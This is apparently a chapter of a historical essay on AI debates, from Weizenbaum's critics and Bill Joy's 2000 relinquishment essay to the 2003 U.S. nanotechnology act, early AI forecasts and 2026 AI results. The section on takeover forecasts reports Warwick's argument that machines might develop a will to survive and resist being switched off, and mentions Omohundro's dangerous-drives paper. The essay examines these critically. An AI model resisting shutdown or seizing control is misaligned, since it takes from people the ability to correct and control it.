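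Buchanan mainly objected that Weizenbaum did not think scientists owed anyone an explanation for stopping research. In a passage about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, Weizenbaum had asked why the obligation to protect life from being treated as an object should need explaining. Buchanan replied that this research might bring great health benefits as well as dangers, and that the public and its representatives could not make informed decisions if scientists gave no reasons for halting or continuing it.

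A story Weizenbaum told about the Vietnam War helps explain his attitude. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but felt that a moral objection was not enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. Weizenbaum's lesson was that people who accept only practical reasons can end up designing a new weapon when they meant to oppose an old one. Yet "it is wrong to kill these people" is also a reason, which everybody can understand and debate. The scientists needed the confidence to give that reason rather than permission to object without giving it.

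Weizenbaum said that he was asking others only to have the courage to say no when an "inner voice" told them an act was wrong, not to adopt his own criteria. Buchanan answered that knowing a stranger has consulted his conscience does not necessarily make us feel safer. He preferred Wiener's policy of dividing the work between people and computers, without stopping any research. He still recommended the book's main questions to every scientist. Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that the review was too deep to answer without considerable thought, and that he would not find the time for it.

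### McCarthy's counterattack

McCarthy's review was much more hostile, and he later reprinted it under the title "An unreasonable book" in *Defending AI Research*. The draft he circulated in 1976 linked the book to the politics of the new left and to academic quarrels at MIT. Weizenbaum compared the new left charge to calling someone a "commie" and described the charge about MIT as "bizarre and absurd". In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) conceded that the remark about the new left was not central. He also withdrew a claim that science was the main source of knowledge, after Weizenbaum asked whether he had needed science to know who his father was.

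Several of McCarthy's other objections are serious. He disputed the idea that computers must be alien because their experience is different, citing people who are both deaf and blind yet develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. They show that someone can understand the world without a great deal of the usual experience. But they also have human bodies, grow up among other people and expect to die, so they are weaker evidence about computers than McCarthy supposed.

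He also refused to blame rationality when a computer model produced bad advice. If the Defense Department or anyone else put false assumptions into a program, he wrote, critics should attack the assumptions. This is sound, but it doesn't address Weizenbaum's worry that people would fail to look for the assumptions because the answer came from a computer.

Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed less about psychotherapy than they seemed to. Weizenbaum had pointed out that a lobotomy "cures" some disorders but does the patient terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that a lobotomy is not a cure if it destroys essential parts of a personality. So both thought that a treatment fails if it leaves someone less of a person. They disagreed about whether treatment by machine must do this, and neither had evidence from patients. McCarthy did not support any existing system and considered the work premature,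 but he wanted to know what would be immoral about testing one with the usual precautions of medicine.

McCarthy worried most about attempts to control research. Weizenbaum had called some projects "obscene", and McCarthy asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of avoiding one. He argued that once people regard a colleague's work as obscene, they start to ask how to prevent it, and he accused the technology assessment movement of already trying to gain a power of approval over science. Weizenbaum did not want that power for himself or anyone else. He wrote that people needed no experts or priests to tell them what was right, and that even views he considered dangerous should be discussed rather than suppressed.

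But that left Weizenbaum with little to say against a researcher whose conscience was clear. If each scientist decides alone, a project needs only one capable and willing person to go ahead. If a committee decides instead, McCarthy's student deserves to know the rules in advance, and Weizenbaum had not written any.

McCarthy proposed to settle the matter in a public debate at MIT that would leave out the Defense Department and academic politics. Lederberg (1976) remarked in *Weizenbaum book reviews* that other readers were already debating it over the early computer networks. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Benjamin Kuipers (1976) wrote from MIT to tell McCarthy that his review was very well done, but enclosed a list of the book's good points. He thought "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers had obscured them. Michie, who also reviewed the book, thought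 that reason and technology were on balance forces for good, and that scientists who agreed would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy".

### On television and afterward

Michie and Weizenbaum met in 1984 on the British television program *Voices*. The columnist David Tebbutt hated it. In *Good Data Going Bad*, Tebbutt (1984) described Michie as supercilious and more interested in scoring points than in the subject. Tebbutt wrote that Michie kept interrupting, while Weizenbaum struggled for words and "looked defeated throughout".

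Tebbutt nevertheless thought Weizenbaum had a point. One of Weizenbaum's examples was the secret American bombing of Cambodia. Before the records went to the Pentagon, a computer replaced the coordinates of the real targets with those of legitimate ones in Vietnam. Another computer at the Pentagon then produced summaries that "proved" no illegal raids had taken place, and officials believed them because they came from a computer. The example supports Weizenbaum's warning about misplaced trust, but not a case against AI in particular, because people arranged the deception and no intelligent machine was involved.

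Michie answered that advanced systems should be able to explain their reasoning. An explanation might have exposed the false coordinates if anybody had asked for one. It would not help with Weizenbaum's other concern, that people could no longer dismantle complicated systems without replacing them. By 1984, eight years after his critics had accused him of wanting to refuse too much, Weizenbaum thought it was too late to refuse some systems easily.

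Some of Weizenbaum's colleagues had grown tired of him. In October 1983 he had attacked a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck on Japan's plans for intelligent computers. In their reply in The New York Review of Books, they called him "the Torquemada of computing", after the head of the Spanish Inquisition.

Powell rejects the view, often presented by historians, that Weizenbaum was a lone dissenter in a complacent profession. She rightly notes that he and Michie both worried about incomprehensible programs and about people's image of themselves. But Michie thought better programs and better-informed users could deal with these worries, while Weizenbaum thought people would sometimes have to do without the program.

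*When Humans Prefer a Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025) treats whether human thought is "entirely computable" as the central question, and Weizenbaum answered no. His case does not have to rest on that answer, because even if a computer could reproduce every human thought, people might still want another person to sentence or comfort them, just as they might want a friend rather than a better speaker at a funeral.

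The New Republic's article begins with a modern counterpart to ELIZA's users, OpenAI's head of safety, who in September 2023 described having "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT in its new voice mode. ELIZA was far less capable but also moved people, so users' feelings are poor evidence of how much either program understands. Those feelings better support Weizenbaum's observation in the 1960s that people will confide in a machine long before anyone has decided whether they should.

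## What did Bill Joy ask for in 2000, and how did Silicon Valley answer?

Weizenbaum had asked individual scientists to refuse work they knew was wrong. In an April 2000 essay, Bill Joy went much further and asked humanity to give up certain research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of atoms and molecules). Most of the technologists who answered him in print rejected this proposal, including some who shared his fears. His essay also reached Congress, which passed a law in 2003 to promote nanotechnology and, in the same law, directed officials to consider superhuman AI.

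### A warning from inside the industry

Joy's technical record made it hard for critics to dismiss him as ignorant of technology. As a graduate student he developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He then cofounded Sun Microsystems and helped design its processors and its Java software. Markoff (2000) called him "an unlikely prophet" breaking ranks with a self-congratulatory industry. That report appeared on March 13, three days after the Nasdaq stock index hit its dot-com peak.

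*Wired* was also an unlikely place for such a warning. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, called the magazine "a cheerleader for the digital age". They thought its turn from cheering to warning was important in itself (Brown and Duguid, 2000, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*). Joy had given a shorter version of the argument to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, but the academy could not print the talk until *Wired* had run the essay (Joy, 2000, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*).

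### Machines that copy themselves

Joy worried most about technologies that could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". If a device copied itself every hour, and each copy did the same, there would be more than a million after twenty hours, given enough material and energy. Germs already multiply this way, and Joy expected tiny machines and eventually robots to do so too.

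He also thought these technologies would be much easier to obtain than earlier weapons. Building a nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause destruction on a scale that only governments had managed before. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He was thinking of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist loses his mind after his family is murdered and releases a disease. Joy remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

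Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous, had described artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem, and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident might cause it, even if nobody intended harm.

Joy's argument about robots relied on a later book in which Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America. After land joined North and South America, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected companies run by robots to compete for matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output and using the money to support people.

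Joy grouped these dangers because they all involve replication, but they would come about in different ways. Someone would have to release a plague, deliberately or by accident, while Moravec's robots could displace people by outbidding them in an ordinary market. People could lose their place in the world this way without any machine seizing power or any government handing it over. It would also happen more slowly. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy did not find this comforting. People can get used to a change they would have refused if they had seen all of it at once.

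Joy's experience made him more pessimistic. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with limited success, and he concluded that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. That is a good reason to doubt that a complicated safeguard will work the first time, and some reason to doubt that anyone would soon build a working self-copying robot.

Joy considered two alternatives to stopping. Drexler had proposed a planetary immune system of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but Joy feared it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. Others suggested settling space, but Joy asked who would be responsible for everyone left behind, and whether the settlers would take the problem with them.

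### What relinquishment meant

Joy concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic choice. Relinquishment went further than Weizenbaum's limits on the uses of computers because it covered knowledge itself. Joy reasoned that if knowledge alone can cause a catastrophe, a rule about how people may use it comes too late.

Joy never listed the research he wanted people to stop. He did not oppose all genetic engineering, since he approved of golden rice, a crop with an added source of vitamin A, if its developers took proper care. He once wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies within the three fields, but elsewhere he treated the fields themselves as too powerful to defend against. His critics mostly responded to the idea of giving up whole fields.

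Joy took hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons and the treaties that followed, and he wanted a similar system of inspection on a far larger scale. Inspectors would have to check companies' laboratories and look for forbidden work online. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets before they accepted this. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it. Joy admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom, and that they would strongly resist this loss.

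He also said that verification is harder the more forbidden work looks like legitimate work, which was a problem for his own plan. A laboratory that develops a vaccine may look much like one that develops a plague, and an inspector has little to find if a project needs no rare materials or large buildings. Joy feared these technologies because they needed neither, but that was also a reason to doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on them. AI has so far fit this description less well than he expected, because training the most capable models takes huge data centers, which are easier to find than a small laboratory.

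Joy hoped humanity could agree on what it wanted and why, which he thought would make the future much less dangerous. He wanted people to reconsider their idea of a perfect world. Kurzweil hoped for near immortality through robotics, but Joy preferred fraternity, an ideal he took from the French writer Jacques Attali, in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others. He also asked whether people needed still more knowledge and possessions badly enough to risk extinction for them.

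This is a clear call for deliberation about purposes, but Joy had little idea how it would work. He raised the issues at two Aspen Institute events and proposed that the American Academy take them up with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists and others had discussed arms control since 1957. Those are meetings of experts, which fall far short of an agreement "as a species". Joy wrote that such a dialogue would be more practical if people had become wiser over the past few thousand years. If relinquishment had to wait for this agreement, it might never start, and he believed the last chance to take control was approaching fast. In the meantime, he could only ask individual scientists to refuse dangerous work.

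### Kurzweil: give up less

Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation with Searle had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies Joy feared were impossible, and that he and Joy disagreed only about how much to relinquish.

Kurzweil argued that nobody could stop nanotechnology as a field because engineers in every industry were making things smaller, for many different reasons, and would arrive at it anyway. He said a ban would also deprive people with cancer of treatments and be "economic suicide" for any country that obeyed it. It would drive the work underground, where terrorists might end up with a monopoly on the expertise.

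Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, had drafted a guideline against building machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed that machines get the instructions for their own reproduction from a secure central computer rather than carry them, so people could stop the copying by shutting off the signal. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance.

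Kurzweil was right about broad bans on nanotechnology, and Merkle's design is better than a general appeal for caution because an engineer can check whether a machine follows it. But terrorists who would ignore a ban would also ignore a guideline, so fine-grained relinquishment mainly protects against accidents by careful people. It also works only if the dangerous feature can be separated from the useful ones. Self-copying in the wild can be, since a medical device doesn't need it. Kurzweil warned in the same article that nobody could count on intelligent robots to stay friendly, but he named no comparable feature for them. The ability to plan, for example, makes a robot both useful and dangerous.

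He took some comfort from computer viruses. They copy themselves, but he estimated that the damage they do is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people get from computers. If a virus were deadly, he added, people would respond with far more energy. That may be true, but defenders improve antivirus software by studying attacks that have already succeeded somewhere, and they might not get enough chances to learn from a deadly replicator.

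In his last sentence, Kurzweil said that people must use these technologies to advance human values, despite an apparent "lack of consensus on what those values should be". He did not discuss this lack of consensus further, though Joy had thought it was a large part of the danger.

### More: the essay was ignorant and its remedy wrong

The philosopher Max More answered more angrily. He led the Extropy Institute, an organization of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", and accused Joy of ignoring people who had studied these questions for years.

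The accusation of ignorance is mostly unfair. Joy's essay discusses books by Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil, and explains why Drexler started the Foresight Institute, yet More wrote that Joy showed no sign of having read their work. Joy also discussed Kurzweil's idea that people would gradually merge with machines, and doubted that whoever emerged would still be human. More missed this and thought the supposed omission odd. He also misreported the famous conversation, putting Moravec in Searle's place. His complaint that Joy had dismissed the field's proposed safeguards quickly was better justified.

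More's practical objection is more serious. He argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that offered them cures and weapons, and that if only the responsible ones stopped, the others would gain power over them. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and build defenses first. This adds a duty to hurry to the inevitability argument. It is convincing if a defender's lead brings protection, as it might with vaccines. It is weaker for the robots, because building an uncontrollable machine first would not make a country safer.

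More also considered the harm of waiting, which Joy had hardly done. People die every day of diseases that new technology might cure, and he called aging and death the "serial extinction" of humanity. Anyone who proposes a pause owes an answer to the people who would die during it. But extinction would kill the sick people More wanted to save along with everyone else, and it would also prevent future generations from ever living.

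More admitted that his values differed from Joy's. He wrote that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found "mere survival" inadequate and valued the search for knowledge and the drive to surpass human limits. He noted that Joy wanted to protect humanity's position as the dominant species, and saw no good reason to do so. A person may accept a risk of death to become something greater, but More was recommending that risk for everyone, including people who did not want to change.

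### Brown and Duguid: people will push back

Brown and Duguid thought that Joy saw technology clearly but largely overlooked people. In the 1950s, they recalled, forecasters expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbors and treaties greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetic engineering had seemed just as unstoppable until about a year before Joy's essay, when consumers boycotted modified foods and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

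Brown and Duguid developed the point in a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They reported that experts in 1974 had expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Forecasters had also expected the internet to free people from offices and let them work for themselves. Yet between 1994 and 1999, as the internet spread, the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell for the first time in any five-year period since 1960. Brown and Duguid said that futurists count "1, 2, 3, . . . one million", as if every step after the first were easy.

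This is a good answer to anyone who thinks technology follows a fixed path, which includes Kurzweil and More as much as Joy. If protesters and regulators can slow nuclear power, then Kurzweil and More were too sure that nobody could slow anything. But it is a poor reason to ignore Joy. Brown and Duguid said that earlier prophets of doom, such as Thomas Malthus, had helped prevent what they predicted by alarming people. They were grateful to Joy for sounding an alarm, but complained that he had thought little about how people should respond.

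But some of the resistance to nuclear power, one of Brown and Duguid's examples, came from neighbors of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after accidents that people could survive and learn from. Joy feared technologies whose first accident humanity might not survive. Brown and Duguid replied that any replicator depends on its surroundings for materials, which would limit its spread. That is a fair point about gray goo, but a disease gets its materials from the bodies of its victims.

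They were dismissive of robots. They wrote that machines were handicapped by their inability to learn "in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old child. Samuel's checkers program was already some evidence against the first claim, but most readers in 2000 would have found both claims sensible.

### Dertouzos: nobody can see that far

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, objected that no one could choose technologies in advance. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he recalled that engineers built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to save the government from buying more computers, but it succeeded because it let people share information. Military engineers developed radar for war, and it became essential to air travel. He argued that people cannot agree even in hindsight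 on whether cars have been good for society, so Joy was arrogant to think people could judge inventions that did not exist yet.

Dertouzos showed that forecasts of how people will use a technology are often wrong, but that doesn't justify going ahead with it. If nobody can foresee the consequences, Joy's critics are guessing that they will be acceptable, just as Joy is guessing that they won't. It then matters more whether people can undo a mistake, which a city can do with a road it regrets building but nobody can do with a germ that has spread around the world.

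He also said that faster chips would not make computers more intelligent, just as people do not get brighter by moving their arms faster. He wanted to wait until something more than imagination supported the fears, and to stay "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". Like the group at Villa Serbelloni, he did not say what evidence would end the waiting. His plan also depended on people recognizing an imminent danger in time, though he had argued that they are bad at seeing where technology leads. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), Kurzweil agreed with him about relinquishment but called his skepticism shortsighted, since machines were already "getting smarter".

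### An attack on enterprise?

George Gilder, the technology writer who had run the conference where Joy met Kurzweil, and the writer Richard Vigilante treated the essay as an attack on enterprise. Joy did complain of an "age of triumphant commercialism", point out that nobody profits from publicizing dangers, and want people to find creative outlets beyond "the culture of perpetual economic growth". Inspectors in every company's laboratory would also give governments a lot of power over business, and anyone who proposes them should say who would restrain the inspectors.

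Joy had helped found a large company, and he wrote that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life. His argument about self-replicating technologies would be just as strong if government laboratories did all the work. He was concerned with business mostly because companies would compete to develop these technologies and sell them widely. Someone who admires free markets can accept that description and still worry about where the competition leads.

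In 2001 Joy remarked that the high-tech world had hardly responded to him. His essay had drawn many replies, including one from Xerox's chief scientist and one from the founder of several technology companies, but they argued about the essay, and none committed a company to doing anything differently. If Joy was hoping that colleagues would join him in giving something up, he was right to be disappointed.

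Joy left Sun in 2003 and in 2005 became a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that invests in new technology companies. In *Bill Joy At TED*, Danaylov (2010) describes the outcry from people who had called Joy a Luddite, and contrasts his 2000 essay with the milder message of a later talk, that people cannot pick the future but can steer it. An investor can steer it a little by choosing what to fund, but an entrepreneur turned down by one firm can go to another.

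### The hearing of 2003

By then the government was already paying for nanotechnology. On April 9, 2003, the House Committee on Science met to discuss its effects on society and a bill to support more research. In a briefing printed in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the committee credited Joy's article with energizing the debate, though it noted that many experts thought the article belonged in science fiction. It added that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of intelligent, self-copying machines, had since brought the same fears to a wider public.

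The four witnesses included Kurzweil but not Joy. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), Kurzweil called continued research a "moral imperative" because there was still suffering in the world. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, told the committee that her field had considered moratoria more than a decade earlier and rejected them as infeasible. She said it would be "unilateral disarmament" for the United States not to develop the technology.

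Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, was more concerned about the tiny particles companies were already putting into products such as cosmetics. These particles can reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot, and researchers knew little about the effects. In 2001, the National Science Foundation had invited proposals for research on the social implications of nanotechnology, but it received few and funded none. Colvin wanted Congress to reserve money for studying the consequences, and the committee discussed reserving 5 percent.

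The fourth witness, the political theorist Langdon Winner, came closest to Joy's question about what people wanted. He said it was common sense for a country to decide what it needs first and then look for tools to meet those needs. He complained that nanotechnologists were doing the reverse by developing powerful tools and then searching for uses that would attract money. He also told the committee that promoters like to call a change "inevitable" because this makes other people feel they have no right to a say. Winner (2003) later wrote that he was the only witness to question the basic case for supporting nanotechnology over other national needs.

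Winner proposed panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, who would hear experts from different sides and advise Congress. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, feared that such panels would give a forum to "the very nuts" who had turned Europe against genetically modified crops. But the questions Winner suggested for the first panels were quite tame. He wanted them to ask whether military uses of nanotechnology would make Americans safer and whether industrial uses would create jobs. A panel could answer both of these questions about effects without considering what the technology was for.

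Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, then changed the subject to machine intelligence. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe", since it had produced the atomic bomb, and asked each witness how many years it would take some branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26, Colvin 45, and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner answered, "Actually, I hope never." He thought the public would be profoundly distressed to learn that its money might help create a successor species. Peterson was surprised that the question had come up. The next member asked about genetically modified crops.

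### What became law

In November 2003 the U.S. Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which became law on December 3. The act set up a national research program and required it to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns as the technology developed. These included the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Sherman had raised that possibility in April, so the clause probably goes back to him. The act's section on outside evaluations also lists self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and AI among the subjects for study.

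Winner's panels survived as one of several suggested ways to hold public discussions. The program had to consider the public's concerns but did not have to stop any research because of them. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, promised public involvement and also said, the American Institute of Physics reported, that the United States was the leader in nanotechnology "and must remain so". Congress made thinking about the risks part of the effort to win a race, whereas Joy had wanted people to decide what to give up before one began.

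### Why nanotechnology and not AI?

In 2000, More noticed that runaway AI received less attention than nanotechnology. He suggested this was because AI seemed to move further away with every step toward it. Expert opinion supports this explanation. Brown, Duguid and Dertouzos told readers that intelligent machines were nowhere in sight, and a politician who trusted them had little reason to hold a hearing.

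Yet Colvin told the committee that most academic researchers also saw substantial problems with the idea of self-replicating machines, on which the gray goo scenario depends. Doubts about feasibility therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Nanotechnology also posed an ordinary health question that scientists could start studying at once, while nobody at the hearing proposed an experiment on superhuman intelligence.

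The public already trusted computers, partly because they were familiar. Brown and Duguid pointed out that people had had decades to get used to them, mostly with good publicity, whereas few had any idea what nanotechnology was. Members of the committee repeatedly brought up nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which had lost public support after companies and governments had invested heavily in them. They wanted to settle people's fears about nanotechnology before the same thing happened to it.

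The most important reason is probably that Congress was about to authorize money for nanotechnology, which gave members an occasion to ask what could go wrong and a law to which they could attach conditions. The committee had no similar AI bill before it, so superhuman AI entered the law as a possible product of nanotechnology. A company that pursued it with ordinary computers and better software had no duties under the act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the act authorized money for the agencies only through fiscal year 2008, but many of its other provisions have no end date.

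## How have the early predictions fared?

Most people who put a date on machine intelligence expected it too soon. Nearly all the dated forecasts were about what machines would be able to do. Forecasts that machines would take control are much harder to score because hardly any of them gave a date.

### The dated forecasts

The most famous early forecast comes from a speech Herbert Simon gave in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his partner in writing some of the first AI programs, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to the text in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they expected that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories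 in psychology to take the form of computer programs. They admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". By Burck's account, Simon still stood by all four forecasts in 1964, when no chess program played much better than an advanced novice.

Burck also reported that Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, forecast that in thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people. Good gave at least four dates, which Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a study of past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 1959 Good expected a really useful artificial brain in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

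Vinge dated his prediction more carefully than most because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years. He wrote in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, published *March of the Machines* in 1997 with a promise on the cover of robots with the brain power of cats within five years. Joy's 2000 essay relied on a forecast about hardware.

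| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Typed answers that are extremely hard to tell from a person's | About 2000 | Missed; chatbots can now do this in short conversations |
| Turing, 1951 | Machines that think more intelligently than people, if they come at all | About 2950 | Open; true in some fields |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | World chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late: Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
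| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Important new theorem | 1967 | Missed, but AI has now proved several |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Music that critics value | 1967 | Missed; hard to score since |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories expressed as programs | 1967 | Missed, and still not true |
| Friends of Wiener, 1960 | Master-level chess | 1970–1985 | Correct: about 1983 |
| Minsky, 1964 | Computers smarter than people in many ways | 1994 | Too vague to score |
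| Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Michie's poll, 1972 | Adult human-level machines: 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50, 42% said longer | 1992; 2022; later | The first two groups were too early |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
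| Warwick, 1997 | Robots with the brain power of cats | 2002 | Missed |
| Warwick, 1997 | Robots more intelligent than people | 2007–2047 | Open |
| Joy, 2000 | Computers a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000, enough for human-level machines | 2030 | Open |

Wiener's friends did best, predicting a narrow goal, master-level chess, within a fifteen-year range. A later annotation to Wiener's article dates the first master-level program to roughly 23 years after he wrote. Wiener himself declined to make a prediction about chess because he was no expert at it.

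Small differences in wording can decide whether a forecast failed. Conversable Economist quotes the forecast about psychology as saying that theories would become programs or "qualitative statements", which most of them already were. In Burck's version, the statements had to be about the properties of such programs, which makes it a real forecast, but a wrong one. Minsky's forecast is even harder to judge. Computers were already better than people at arithmetic in 1964, so "in many ways" was either true when he said it or depended on ways he did not list. He was more specific about conversation, and thought that people might have a machine they could talk with reasonably in ten years, in five if researchers worked hard, or never "if we loaf".

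Simon also said in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In 1980 this was plainly wrong. Muehlhauser thinks the forecast sounds less extreme in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. That context makes the forecast milder about employment but not about ability, because people can keep a comparative advantage even when machines do everything better. A lawyer who types faster than anyone else in the office may still hire a typist.

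Early predictions went wrong partly because many of the first AI researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess would have found the core of human thought. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could do nothing else. In 1973, Michie described the opposite mistake: people assume that moving about and handling objects is easy because, after a lifetime of practice, everyone is a "Grandmaster" at it. He wrote that the computer on board the Apollo spacecraft could guide it to the Moon with fairly simple equations, but that it would be much harder to send a robot "down to the tobacconist and back", since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. Even so, he wrote that complete working models of an intelligent system, at the most primitive level, did not seem very far off.

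### Forecasts of takeover

No one in the table gave a date for machines taking over. Butler thought it only a matter of time before machines ruled, Turing expected them to take control "at some stage", and Michie asked about the risk of a takeover. Only Vinge came close, writing that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived.

Warwick thought a takeover was almost inevitable. He argued that businesses would keep automating to save money, that arms races would push armies to give their weapons more autonomy, and that machines that happened to develop a will to survive would resist being switched off. The first two arguments are much like Cade's and don't depend on machines wanting anything. Warwick weakened his case by treating existing machines as if they already wanted things. He wrote that Deep Blue had deliberately let Kasparov win their match in 1996, after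 showing in the first game who was better. One reviewer, John Durant, replied that "we use the machines; they don't use us".

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) separates dated forecasts from scenarios, which describe what will follow if certain conditions are met. Most warnings of a takeover are scenarios. Good described what would follow if people built an ultraintelligent machine. Nobody has built one, so the failure of his predicted dates, 1978 and 2000, neither tested nor supported the rest of his argument. A scenario whose condition is decades away can go unrefuted for a long time without any evidence in its favor.

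Scenarios can also be overstated. Armstrong and colleagues examined a paper by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend toward certain dangerous behaviors. They judged the paper much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. The same is true of Warwick's book and Turing's second talk.

### How far has human supremacy gone?

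In the last four months of 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved, with extensive help from AI, that this can happen even without the outside force, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

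A machine has now proved the kind of theorem Simon and Newell predicted, 59 years after their deadline. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude found an operator that does not, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Two days later, papers from OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes the spaces that an internal model constructed, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

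AI has also improved quickly at unfamiliar puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

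Models do less well at ordinary professional work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that none of the six met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

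A system can settle a question about four-dimensional spheres and then write a report that misses the point, because a computer can check whether a proof is right but not whether a report has picked out what matters. With proofs, a developer can let thousands of agents try and keep whatever passes. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

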